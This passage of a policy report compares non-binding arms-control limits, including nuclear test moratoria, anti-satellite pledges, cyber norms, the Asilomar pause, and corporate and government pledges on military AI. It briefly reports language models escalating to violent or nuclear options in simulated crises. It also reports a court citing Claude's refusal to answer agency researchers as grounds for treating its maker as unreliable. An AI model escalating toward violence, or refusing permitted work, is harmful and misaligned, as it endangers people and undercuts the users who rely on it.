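But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Each of them can therefore block it, and no vote in the Assembly can change that. In September 2026, nine of these ratifications were still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Most other countries have joined the treaty, and Tonga recently became the 179th party.

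The five main nuclear powers have declared moratoria on nuclear testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea most recently in 2017, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*, a briefing by Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian experts. Together, these three countries have carried out about ten tests in thirty years, counting explosions set off together as one test.

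A nuclear test is hard to hide. The treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, and very small explosions are nearly undetectable from a distance. President Trump has accused China and Russia of testing, which both deny, and without inspections the dispute could continue indefinitely.

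Five nuclear powers stopped testing before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China earlier in 1996. In 1992 the US Congress prohibited American tests after September 1996, but only until another country tested. The prohibition lapsed when India tested in 1998, and the Senate rejected the treaty the following year, but the United States still did not test. Signing a treaty creates some duty not to undermine it, but that duty is a weak explanation for so much restraint.

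A better explanation is that the United States had little to gain from more nuclear tests. It had already carried out more than a thousand, and the Arms Control Association (2025) reports an official judgement that its arsenal remains reliable without further testing. China has carried out only 45, so if all countries resumed testing, Chinese designers would probably learn more than American designers would.

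In an earlier moratorium, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of explosions, and the United States followed two weeks later. Both still had much to learn about their weapons, and neither had signed an agreement to stop. The current halt has lasted about ten times as long, probably mainly because countries have less need to test. But the treaty also created a monitoring network that would expose most violations, which nobody had in 1958.

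India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all refused to sign the treaty, have carried out every confirmed nuclear test since September 1996. The treaty may have restrained its signatories, or governments may only have signed once they had finished testing. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998 despite never signing, which is a reason not to give signing much credit for the restraint.

The halt in nuclear testing is now under more strain than at any time since 1996. In October 2025 President Trump suggested that he would order tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and late that year Russia also threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026), in *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, reported that the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, feared that if one nation tests, others will follow. That prospect gives each government a reason to wait, but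 a government may want a test for political reasons even if its scientists do not need one. In 2020 American officials debated resuming tests to gain leverage over China and Russia in arms talks, according to Deep Cuts. In September 2026 the UN disarmament chief was still warning governments not to resume.

### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The strike left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter. China had destroyed a satellite in 2007, the United States in 2008 and India in 2019.

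In April 2022, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly from Earth at satellites. That December, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling on all countries to make the same pledge. Nine states, including China and Russia, voted against it, and nine, including India, abstained. Of the four countries that had used such missiles against satellites since 2007, only the United States voted for the resolution.

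More than thirty states have made the pledge, mostly American allies without the weapon. The number of votes for the resolution was far above the threshold of 65 states in the theory of turning points, but the number of pledges was well below it. The pledges are the better measure, because voting for the resolution did not commit a government to anything. On that measure, the norm had neither enough adopters nor most of the critical states.

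The rule is clear, and a breach would be obvious within hours because several countries and some companies track objects in orbit, and a destroyed satellite leaves hundreds of pieces of debris. But the pledge covers very little. It allows governments to own the missiles, to fire them at an empty point in space, to jam satellites, and to shoot them down in a war.

In the three years after the American pledge, nobody reported another destructive test. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare, with four in the fifteen years before it. If tests happened at random at that rate, a three-year gap would occur about 45 percent of the time. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. It no longer needed such tests, since it had shown in 2008 that an existing missile-defence interceptor could hit a satellite.

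China and Russia objected that the pledge left American weapons in place and preferred a binding treaty on weapons in space. Russia later opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments seem to choose between binding and non-binding limits mainly by what each would require them to give up.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union together had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons on ships, on land in Europe, and in Soviet republics that were about to become independent. These included artillery shells and, on the Soviet side, nuclear landmines. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials feared that the Soviet government would lose control of some of its short-range weapons.

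On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. Under normal circumstances, its ships and attack submarines would also no longer carry short-range nuclear weapons. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, but did not wait for an agreement. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

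Both sides acted quickly. By May 1992 all the Soviet short-range warheads in the other republics had reached Russia, and by July the United States had brought home the weapons Bush had named. A treaty would have taken too long. The first strategic arms reduction treaty took nine years to negotiate and another three to enter into force, and the Soviet Union dissolved before it did.

These pledges went much further than most agreements in this report, but they included no inspections, so neither government could easily see what the other had on its ships or in its storage bunkers. From 2004, American officials said publicly that they doubted Russia had kept all its promises, particularly on warheads for ground-launched missiles. Russia denied breaking them, and there was no shared count of the weapons to settle the question. In 2023, President Putin said that Russia had moved nuclear warheads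 to Belarus, three decades after withdrawing its warheads from the country.

Part of the change Bush announced was already under way. He had cancelled new nuclear artillery shells and a new short-range missile in 1990 because Germany was uniting and the Soviet army was leaving Central Europe. Nuclear shells with a range of a few dozen kilometres would have exploded on German soil. The American army and navy had little use for these weapons and were glad to stop guarding them.

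The Soviet response looks more like an effect of the pledge. Gorbachev had his own reasons to bring the warheads home, but he acted within days of Bush and named many of the same types of weapon. Without the American offer, he would have had to persuade his generals to disarm alone while his authority was collapsing. So the pledge probably determined the speed and extent of the Soviet cuts, even if both governments already wanted to make them.

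### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct, which 93 states launched in 2002, covers ballistic missiles that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Subscribers agree to show "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying the missiles. They also agree to announce launches in advance and to report on their missile policies each year. The Code now has more than 140 subscribers, including Russia, the United States and, since 2016, India. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

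The promise of restraint has had no obvious effect. India, Russia and the United States have all kept developing long-range missiles. This does not clearly break the Code, because any government can say it has shown as much restraint as its situation allowed.

The promise to announce launches under the Hague Code of Conduct has changed governments' behavior more, but slowly. The Soviet Union and the United States had agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, so for them the Code widened an existing practice. Even so, the United States took years to start sending notices to the other subscribers, and Russia suspended its own notices in 2008, complaining that others were not doing their part. Radar and satellites can detect an unannounced launch, but the notices are confidential, so the public cannot tell which government failed to send one.

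A government can easily check whether it has sent a launch notice, but it can argue indefinitely about whether it has shown restraint. This suggests that clear wording helps. However, sending a notice is also a much smaller concession than giving up a missile, and we cannot tell from the Hague Code of Conduct alone which explanation is right. States can also cooperate this way without joining the Code. India and Pakistan were both outside it in 2005, when they agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests.

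### The UN norms for cyberspace

In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply. Another protects the teams that respond to computer emergencies. On 23 December that year, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to call on all its members to follow the norms.

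On the same day, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack and with releasing the NotPetya malware in 2017, which caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Russia denied involvement. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy and water systems so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China also denied involvement. Press reports have described American intrusions into Russia's power grid.

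Every state had endorsed the norm on infrastructure, including the critical ones, so its support should have made it the strongest norm of all, but its wording was weak. It covers only activity that is "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, and governments disagreed about what those obligations were. In 2017 the next group of experts broke up, mainly over how international law applies to conflict in cyberspace.

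The following year, the United States and Russia sponsored separate UN groups on the same subject. In 2020 the American delegate wanted states to concentrate on existing law and called talk of new law premature. The Russian delegate wanted a binding instrument and considered it dangerous to apply humanitarian law to cyberspace automatically in peacetime. This dispute fits Shaffer and Pollack's argument that powerful states that disagree are more likely to use new rules and rival forums to undermine rules they dislike. Shaffer and Pollack found that scholars usually expect soft and hard law to support each other.

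Governments also take so long to accuse anyone of a breach that the attacker already has what it wanted by then. They took about eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and American prosecutors took almost five years to bring charges over the 2015 blackout. Attackers can route attacks through other countries or leave them to criminal groups, and governments often do not want to reveal how they identified the attackers.

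The norms have some use, because they give governments a common standard to cite when they accuse one another. They may also have prevented some attacks that officials considered and rejected, which nobody can count. But known behaviour before and after 2015 shows no clear drop in attacks on infrastructure, so the norms did not cause much restraint or formalize restraint that already existed.

### What separates the cases

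The Hague Code has two rows in this table because its two promises had different results.

| Measure | Capable states taking part | Clear rule | Visible breaches | Gain from a breach | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test halt | Nearly all | Yes | Yes, except very small tests | Small for the largest powers | Strong |
| Anti-satellite pledge | One of four | Yes | Yes | Small for the United States | Too early to tell |
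| 1991 withdrawals | Both | Mostly | Rarely | Small in 1991 | Strong at first |
| Hague Code, restraint | Most, but not China | No | No | Large | Little |
| Hague Code, notices | Most, but not China | Yes | Partly | Small | Partial |
| Cyber norms | All | No | Slowly | Large | Little |

Support from the capable states was clearly not enough to make a limit work, since the cyber norms had it and still failed. But a limit does seem to need that support to last. American restraint on nuclear tests would be much harder to defend at home if China and Russia were openly testing, just as Finland and Poland found the mine ban harder to defend with Russia outside it.

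Non-binding limits can work quickly without monitoring, but they offer little protection if a government later changes its mind. The American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 were the deepest of these measures and almost the hardest to check. Both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons, so neither had much reason to suspect cheating. The lack of inspections became a problem only when relations worsened and Russia again found short-range weapons useful.

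The size of the gain from a breach fits the results best. Governments mostly held back when it was small, but not when it was large. This reasoning would be circular if the only evidence of a small gain were that a government held back. For the nuclear cases, there is separate evidence that the gain was small, in the judgement that the American arsenal did not need tests and in the weapons Bush had already cancelled in 1990. Soltvedt (2017) reached a similar conclusion in a very different field, by studying how Norway carried out recommendations from the Arctic Council, a forum of northern governments. The characteristics of the recommendations made some difference, but the most important condition was the absence of "malignancy", a term political scientists use for problems in which the interests of those involved conflict.

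Non-binding limits can still be useful even if they mainly hold where states have little to gain by breaking them, because that gain depends on what other states do. A nuclear test is worth less to the United States if it leads China to test as well, and Gorbachev could withdraw his weapons more safely because Bush had withdrawn his. Each government may be willing to stop if its rivals do too, and a public declaration lets them find that out. A declaration helps much less when one government wants to go ahead regardless.

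Someone also has to turn the pledge into orders or law. Bush could give the orders himself because he commanded the forces that held the weapons. Congress wrote the halt in testing into law. Many of the governments that endorsed the cyber norms had intelligence services that broke into foreign networks, and few announced any change to those services' instructions. Scientists and companies can also make a pledge easier or harder to carry out. The American halt in testing relied on weapons laboratories that could vouch for old warheads without exploding them.

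Without a treaty, the office that ordered a limit can also reverse it, but reversal can take time. American officials have estimated that a fully instrumented nuclear test would need two to three years of preparation, which gives Congress and other governments time to object. A government could reverse limits on anti-satellite missiles or cyber operations faster, because the missiles are ready to fire and a cyber unit can change its targets in an afternoon.

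## What does support from scientists, companies and the public add?

A government that wants an autonomous weapon needs engineers to design it and, usually, companies to supply the parts and software. People outside government can therefore support a non-binding limit in four ways. Experts can devise a practical rule. The people who would do the forbidden work can refuse it or report it. Suppliers can decline to sell what the work requires, and the public can punish a government politically for a breach. The best-known success, a pause in genetic experiments in 1974 and 1975, had all four kinds of support.

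### Experts and uncertain governments

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction* that governments turn to experts mainly when they do not understand a problem, often after a crisis. He called a network of experts an "epistemic community" if its members share values and beliefs about what causes the problem, agree on how to test claims, and work towards a common policy because they think it will improve people's lives. One of his examples is the group of scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer.

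Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes. An interest group does not qualify as one, because it can keep campaigning whatever the evidence shows. A whole profession does not qualify either, because its members usually disagree about policy.

A minister who does not know what a technology will do may not know what is in the country's interest. Experts can influence the decision by explaining the likely results of each option, and their influence lasts longer if they get jobs in ministries and international agencies. But Haas thought power still limits what they can achieve. Governments also consult experts to justify decisions they have already made, or to have someone to blame if things go wrong.

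Experts can influence arms control without agreeing on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that an American epistemic community played a key role in developing the idea of nuclear arms control, although it consisted of several factions united against common rivals. It is harder to say how often such groups succeed, because most later research has looked at single cases and at natural scientists (Cross, 2013, *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*).

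The expert meetings on blinding lasers fit Haas's theory well, because governments were unsure what the weapons would do to people and doctors could tell them.

### The pause on recombinant-DNA experiments

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. Other biologists urged him to stop, and he called off the experiment in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

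New techniques soon made it much easier to join genes. In April 1974 Berg and seven colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until there were safety guidelines. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would use animal viruses. The eight could not agree about a third kind, which inserted random pieces of animal DNA into bacteria, so they left it out of the pause.

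The eight scientists had almost no precedent for asking others to pause experiments. The closest was an agreement among physicists, early in the Second World War, to stop publishing nuclear research that might help Germany. Some of the eight felt that the request interfered with other scientists' freedom to choose their experiments. But four more leading researchers signed, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had done much to make the experiments possible.

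Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this probably means only that no breach became known. Some institutions helped enforce the pause. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments. The British public was already worried about laboratory accidents, because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. A company that sold enzymes for cutting DNA enclosed a notice with one delivery, saying it had supplied them on the understanding that the buyer would not use them for the paused experiments.

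A meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 brought together 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers to discuss recombinant DNA research. The organisers limited the discussion to safety, leaving out biological warfare and whether to do the research at all. Some participants did not want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the voluntary pause on some experiments became a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists did not take the risks seriously. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and applying stricter precautions to the riskier ones. Scientists could then resume most of the work without agreeing that all of it was safe.

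The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made the rules law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. The scientists' promise was therefore without a formal penalty in the United States for only about two years.

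The field was small enough for a few dozen people to know most of the important laboratories, and most of those laboratories depended on the same funder. The scientists also had selfish reasons to cooperate, since they and their assistants would have been the first to fall ill, and a voluntary pause might prevent a harsher law. They gave up little, because the precautions delayed the research by two or three years at most. Within a few years the dangers proved small, and the NIH could relax the rules.

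None of this restrained the Soviet government, which wanted the results for weapons. Its biological weapons programme took up the new genetics in the same years, with its own institutes and money. Western governments learned how large the programme was in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. His case shows how valuable reporting by an insider can be, especially under a treaty without inspectors. But his report came about fifteen years after the programme began, and he had to leave his country to make it.

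### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can now order custom-made DNA by post. In 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. In 2009 several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to check every gene order against a database of dangerous microbes and toxins and to verify the customer's identity, although no government required them to. The consortium has said its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene-making capacity.

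A buyer who fails the check can try one of the companies that make up the other 20 percent. Customers can also order pieces too short for some companies to screen, or make short pieces themselves on a benchtop machine. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus with simple tricks and sent them to 38 companies, 36 of which shipped the DNA. High reported coverage is therefore weak evidence that screening would stop a determined buyer.

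Screening also costs money, so companies that skip it have an advantage. A funder can correct this, as the NIH did for laboratory safety. In 2024 the US government announced that researchers with federal grants would have to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of the policy before it had been fully tested.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA lose few sales by refusing dangerous orders, because hardly any of their customers order the DNA of viruses such as smallpox, but a company that refuses military work may lose its largest customer.

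### Researchers' letters and pledges on autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed it. They expected such weapons to be feasible within years and warned of an arms race in weapons that would be cheap to mass-produce.

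The signatories supported the same policy and presumably shared the values behind it, but AI researchers as a group disagreed about what the weapons would do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, argued that autonomous weapons might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. By Haas's standard, the signatories were at most an epistemic community within a divided field. The letter also left diplomats to define "meaningful" control, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had specified precautions for particular experiments.

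Smaller groups of specialists did more to shape the terms of the negotiations. According to Rosert and Sauer, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which academics formed in 2009, spent several years raising awareness among experts before there was a large public campaign. The idea of defining autonomy by two functions, selecting targets and attacking them, came from American military doctrine, written by experts working for a government that opposed a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigners later adopted this definition. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control".

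In 2018 the same institute organised a more demanding pledge, whose signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations signed at first, including Google DeepMind. Nobody checks whether they keep the promise. Most of the companies that build weapons did not sign, and a researcher in an unrelated field, such as medical imaging, gives up nothing by signing.

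Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help lead research on arms control, and the experiments they cite suggest what researchers could contribute. In one, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Twelve newer models showed similar problems in a later experiment. These findings could give governments a reason to keep such models away from decisions about war, but they come from simulations and provide little evidence about whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor.

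### Google's promise

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Some resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract and promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The employees had influence partly because AI engineers were scarce, and partly because Google earned most of its money from advertising and could easily afford to give up one military contract.

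Project Maven continued with other contractors, including the software company Palantir. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against Google's military contracts, but the company kept them. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on technology that supports national security.

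Google's promise lasted less than seven years. It probably affected what Google sold during that time, but the company could cancel it as easily as it had made it, and no other company was bound by it. A professional pledge with hundreds of signatories is harder to withdraw as a whole, though each signatory can still leave.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* (2026). It was willing to support military work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

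The designation of March 2026 rested on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had misused one law and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products.

The judges in Washington accepted that the government reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The government did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm. Herbert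 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already in government use, but the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

This reasoning causes a problem for any supplier that wants to limit how an army uses its software. A contract clause has little effect unless the supplier can object to a particular use or build refusals into the product, but those same abilities gave the court grounds to treat the supplier as unreliable. The Pentagon's concern is also serious, since commanders do not want to discover during a battle that a company disagrees with them. Agreeing on the permitted uses before delivery could prevent some of these conflicts, but the two sides tried to agree and failed.

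In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

A win for Anthropic would make it safer for companies to refuse, but it would not stop the Pentagon from buying autonomous weapons. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), even the California ruling leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier. At about the time the talks with Anthropic failed, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that people would remain responsible for the use of force under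 the agreement. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have influenced the terms OpenAI asked for, but it did not leave the Pentagon without AI.

### Do the methods used against mines and lasers carry over?

Rosert and Sauer concluded that the methods used to build support for the campaigns against mines and blinding lasers also suit the campaign against autonomous weapons well. All three campaigns won over "gatekeepers", established organisations that largely decide which subjects governments hear about. For weapons, these are mainly Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Autonomous weapons got little political attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012 and 2013. By May 2020, the campaign against them had 160 member organisations in 66 countries and had taught diplomats a good deal about the subject through its briefings.

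The arguments against landmines carry over less well to autonomous weapons. Mine campaigners collected figures from field hospitals and showed photographs of people who had lost limbs. They also publicised studies suggesting that mines had little effect on who won a war, which made it seem that armies would lose little under a ban. Autonomous weapons leave no injury as recognisable as a lost limb or blindness, so campaigners against them have no equivalent evidence to show. Armies are also buying more of these weapons because they find them useful, so campaigners would struggle to show that armies could give them up without losing much.

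The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but Rosert and Sauer thought it made the weapons sound like science fiction and helped opponents call the talks premature. Their criticism of the name has weakened now that the weapons are in use, but their other criticism still applies. Campaigners had stressed that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and better software could make that argument obsolete. Rosert and Sauer preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also recommended a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons, because autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon.

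The 2026 negotiations partly tested these recommendations. The agreed text includes a vaguely worded reference to control but not the reference to ethical considerations. Rosert and Sauer also suggested that the CCW adopt decisions by majority vote, which it has not done. A better argument might therefore have won more support, but Russia could still have vetoed the outcome. With only three campaigns to compare, Rosert and Sauer could not tell which methods matter most.

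Opinion polls show that growing majorities in many countries oppose autonomous weapons, mostly for moral reasons. It is less clear that voters would punish a government for using them. In the earlier example of a non-binding rule, a government facing a serious threat lost 15 units by obeying the rule and 1 unit, from embarrassment, by dropping it. To keep the government from dropping the rule, public anger would have to make it lose more than 15 units. But a government that expected to lose more than 8 units this way would not accept the rule, because its expected gain from accepting falls to zero at 8 units: (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 8) = 0. The public would therefore also have to punish it for refusing. Campaigners against mines tried to punish both refusing and dropping a ban by publishing lists of the governments that supported one and those that opposed it. This works poorly on governments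 that control the press and do not face real elections.

### Replaceable suppliers and governments with their own developers

A single willing supplier can defeat a boycott, much as a single unwilling state can block a treaty negotiated by consensus. Suppose an army can buy the software it needs from any of five companies, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 33 percent chance that all five refuse. That chance improves if the companies agree on a common rule, but competition law can make such agreements risky, and a single company that stays out can win all the orders.

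A supplier can also lose control of its product after selling it. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of small civilian drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through resellers. AI models that anyone can download are even harder to control. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, although Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time.

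A supplier's refusal can delay a weapon if the buyer needs something that few others can make, such as the most advanced chips. The rule should also be clear enough for a salesperson or engineer to recognise a forbidden order. A ban on weapons that attack without a human decision is hard to apply to a navigation program that an army may later connect to a gun. Someone also has to protect those who refuse and penalise those who do not, as the NIH could penalise researchers by withdrawing grants. In defence work the funder is usually the government that wants the weapon, so the threat of losing funding, which was the most effective part of the Asilomar arrangement, discourages refusal.

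Refusal has even less effect on a government that employs its own developers. Russia and China can assign engineers in state laboratories and state-owned companies to military work, and those who refuse or report the work risk prison. If only engineers in open societies refuse, their governments may worry about falling behind and press them harder to do the work. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. That gives companies more influence at first, but a government that considers the technology essential can pay other companies to catch up or develop it itself.

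Experts can still help design limits on weapons when refusing to build them fails. Even a government with plenty of willing engineers may want a limit if its rivals accept one too. It will then need a rule precise enough to put into a weapon's software and a way to check that its rivals have done the same.

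## Do the non-binding measures on military AI meet these conditions?

Since 2023 governments have opened five non-binding measures on military AI for endorsement. The United States wrote one, France wrote another, and the REAIM summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña each produced one. Earlier limits on nuclear tests, missiles and cyber attacks held best when the rule was clear, breaches were visible, the capable states took part, governments turned their pledges into orders, and nobody had much to gain by breaking the rule. The rules on military AI are mostly vague, and outsiders can rarely see a breach. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the latest text.

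### What governments promised

The American text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lists ten measures. Among other things, senior officials should oversee the development of high-consequence systems, and armies should test AI throughout its life, train its users, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. All ten measures use "should", but endorsing governments promise they "will" make their commitment public, implement the measures and "release appropriate information" about how they are doing so.

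That makes the declaration the firmest of the American and REAIM texts. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that its term "military AI capabilities" covers far more than weapons, including payroll software and programs that help decide whom to promote. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration.

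Governments endorsed a Call to Action in The Hague. In its strongest sentence, they say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" (REAIM, 2023). In most of the other paragraphs, they recognise a problem or invite somebody to study it. In one, they warn that an army that is slow to adopt AI may be at a disadvantage.

The Seoul Blueprint for Action (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024) is more specific. Most notably, it adds a paragraph on the importance of human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also calls for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.

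The A Coruña document, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), has the most practical detail. It lists steps an engineer or auditor could act on, such as legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, audit trails, incident reporting, and limiting each system to the uses it has passed tests for. But the governments only "invite" states, companies and universities to take these steps, and say countries should share information voluntarily and "where consistent with national security". The document does not mention nuclear weapons.

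| Measure | Strongest commitment | Endorsements | Leading military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Governments "will work to ensure" human accountability | 57 | China and the United States joined; India and Israel did not |
| US declaration, final text of November 2023 | Governments "will" implement ten measures | 54 by March 2024 | Britain, France and the United States joined; China, India and Israel had not |
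| Seoul, September 2024 | Human control over nuclear use is "especially crucial" | About 60, of nearly 100 countries attending | The United States joined; China declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | An invitation to "conduct legal reviews" | 35 of 85 attending, later 45 | Britain and France joined; China, India, Israel and the United States did not |

Some of these totals vary between sources. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said that more than 60 countries had endorsed the text in The Hague and that people from more than 80 had attended, but the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. For Seoul, Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* gives nearly 60 endorsements, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* gives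 more than 60. The figure of 45 for A Coruña comes from the list in *A Coruña Declaration* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), which has grown by ten since the summit.

None of the REAIM documents requires a government to report on what it has done. The American declaration comes closest, with its promise to release information, but each government decides what is appropriate to release and when.

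The Paris declaration of 2025 concerns human control in AI-enabled weapons, a phrase whose meaning governments were still disputing in Geneva a year later.

### Did wider support come with weaker wording?

In February 2023, the United States published the first version of its declaration, which included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. No other country publicly signed it. By March 2024, more than 50 countries had endorsed a revised version without that clause (Depp 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*).

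According to Depp, many of the signatories were reluctant to set rules for nuclear weapons because they thought that doing so would legitimise the weapons. Most of the objectors had no nuclear weapons, so the rule would not have restricted them. This therefore differs from the usual case, in which an agreement is weakened to win the support of states that want fewer limits on their own forces.

Other parts of the declaration became slightly stronger as countries joined. The first draft required only that defence personnel could audit how developers had built a system, and the final version also requires that the methods and data be transparent to them. The negotiators also added a warning about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too readily.

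The Seoul summit suggests that the nuclear clause could have survived. About 60 governments there accepted very similar wording with the added phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition addresses the worry that Depp describes, and may have been enough to overcome it.

China did not endorse the Seoul text. Experts quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* said Beijing favoured human control of powerful weapons but avoided saying so officially and directly. Two months later President Xi did so with President Biden, so the principle was probably not China's only objection in Seoul.

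Across the three REAIM summits, the texts became more detailed, and support fell after the second. Politics may explain the drop better than the added detail does. Support held up in Seoul, where the text was already much more specific than in The Hague, and politics had changed a great deal by 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that several people at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also attributes the drop to world politics, and notes that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

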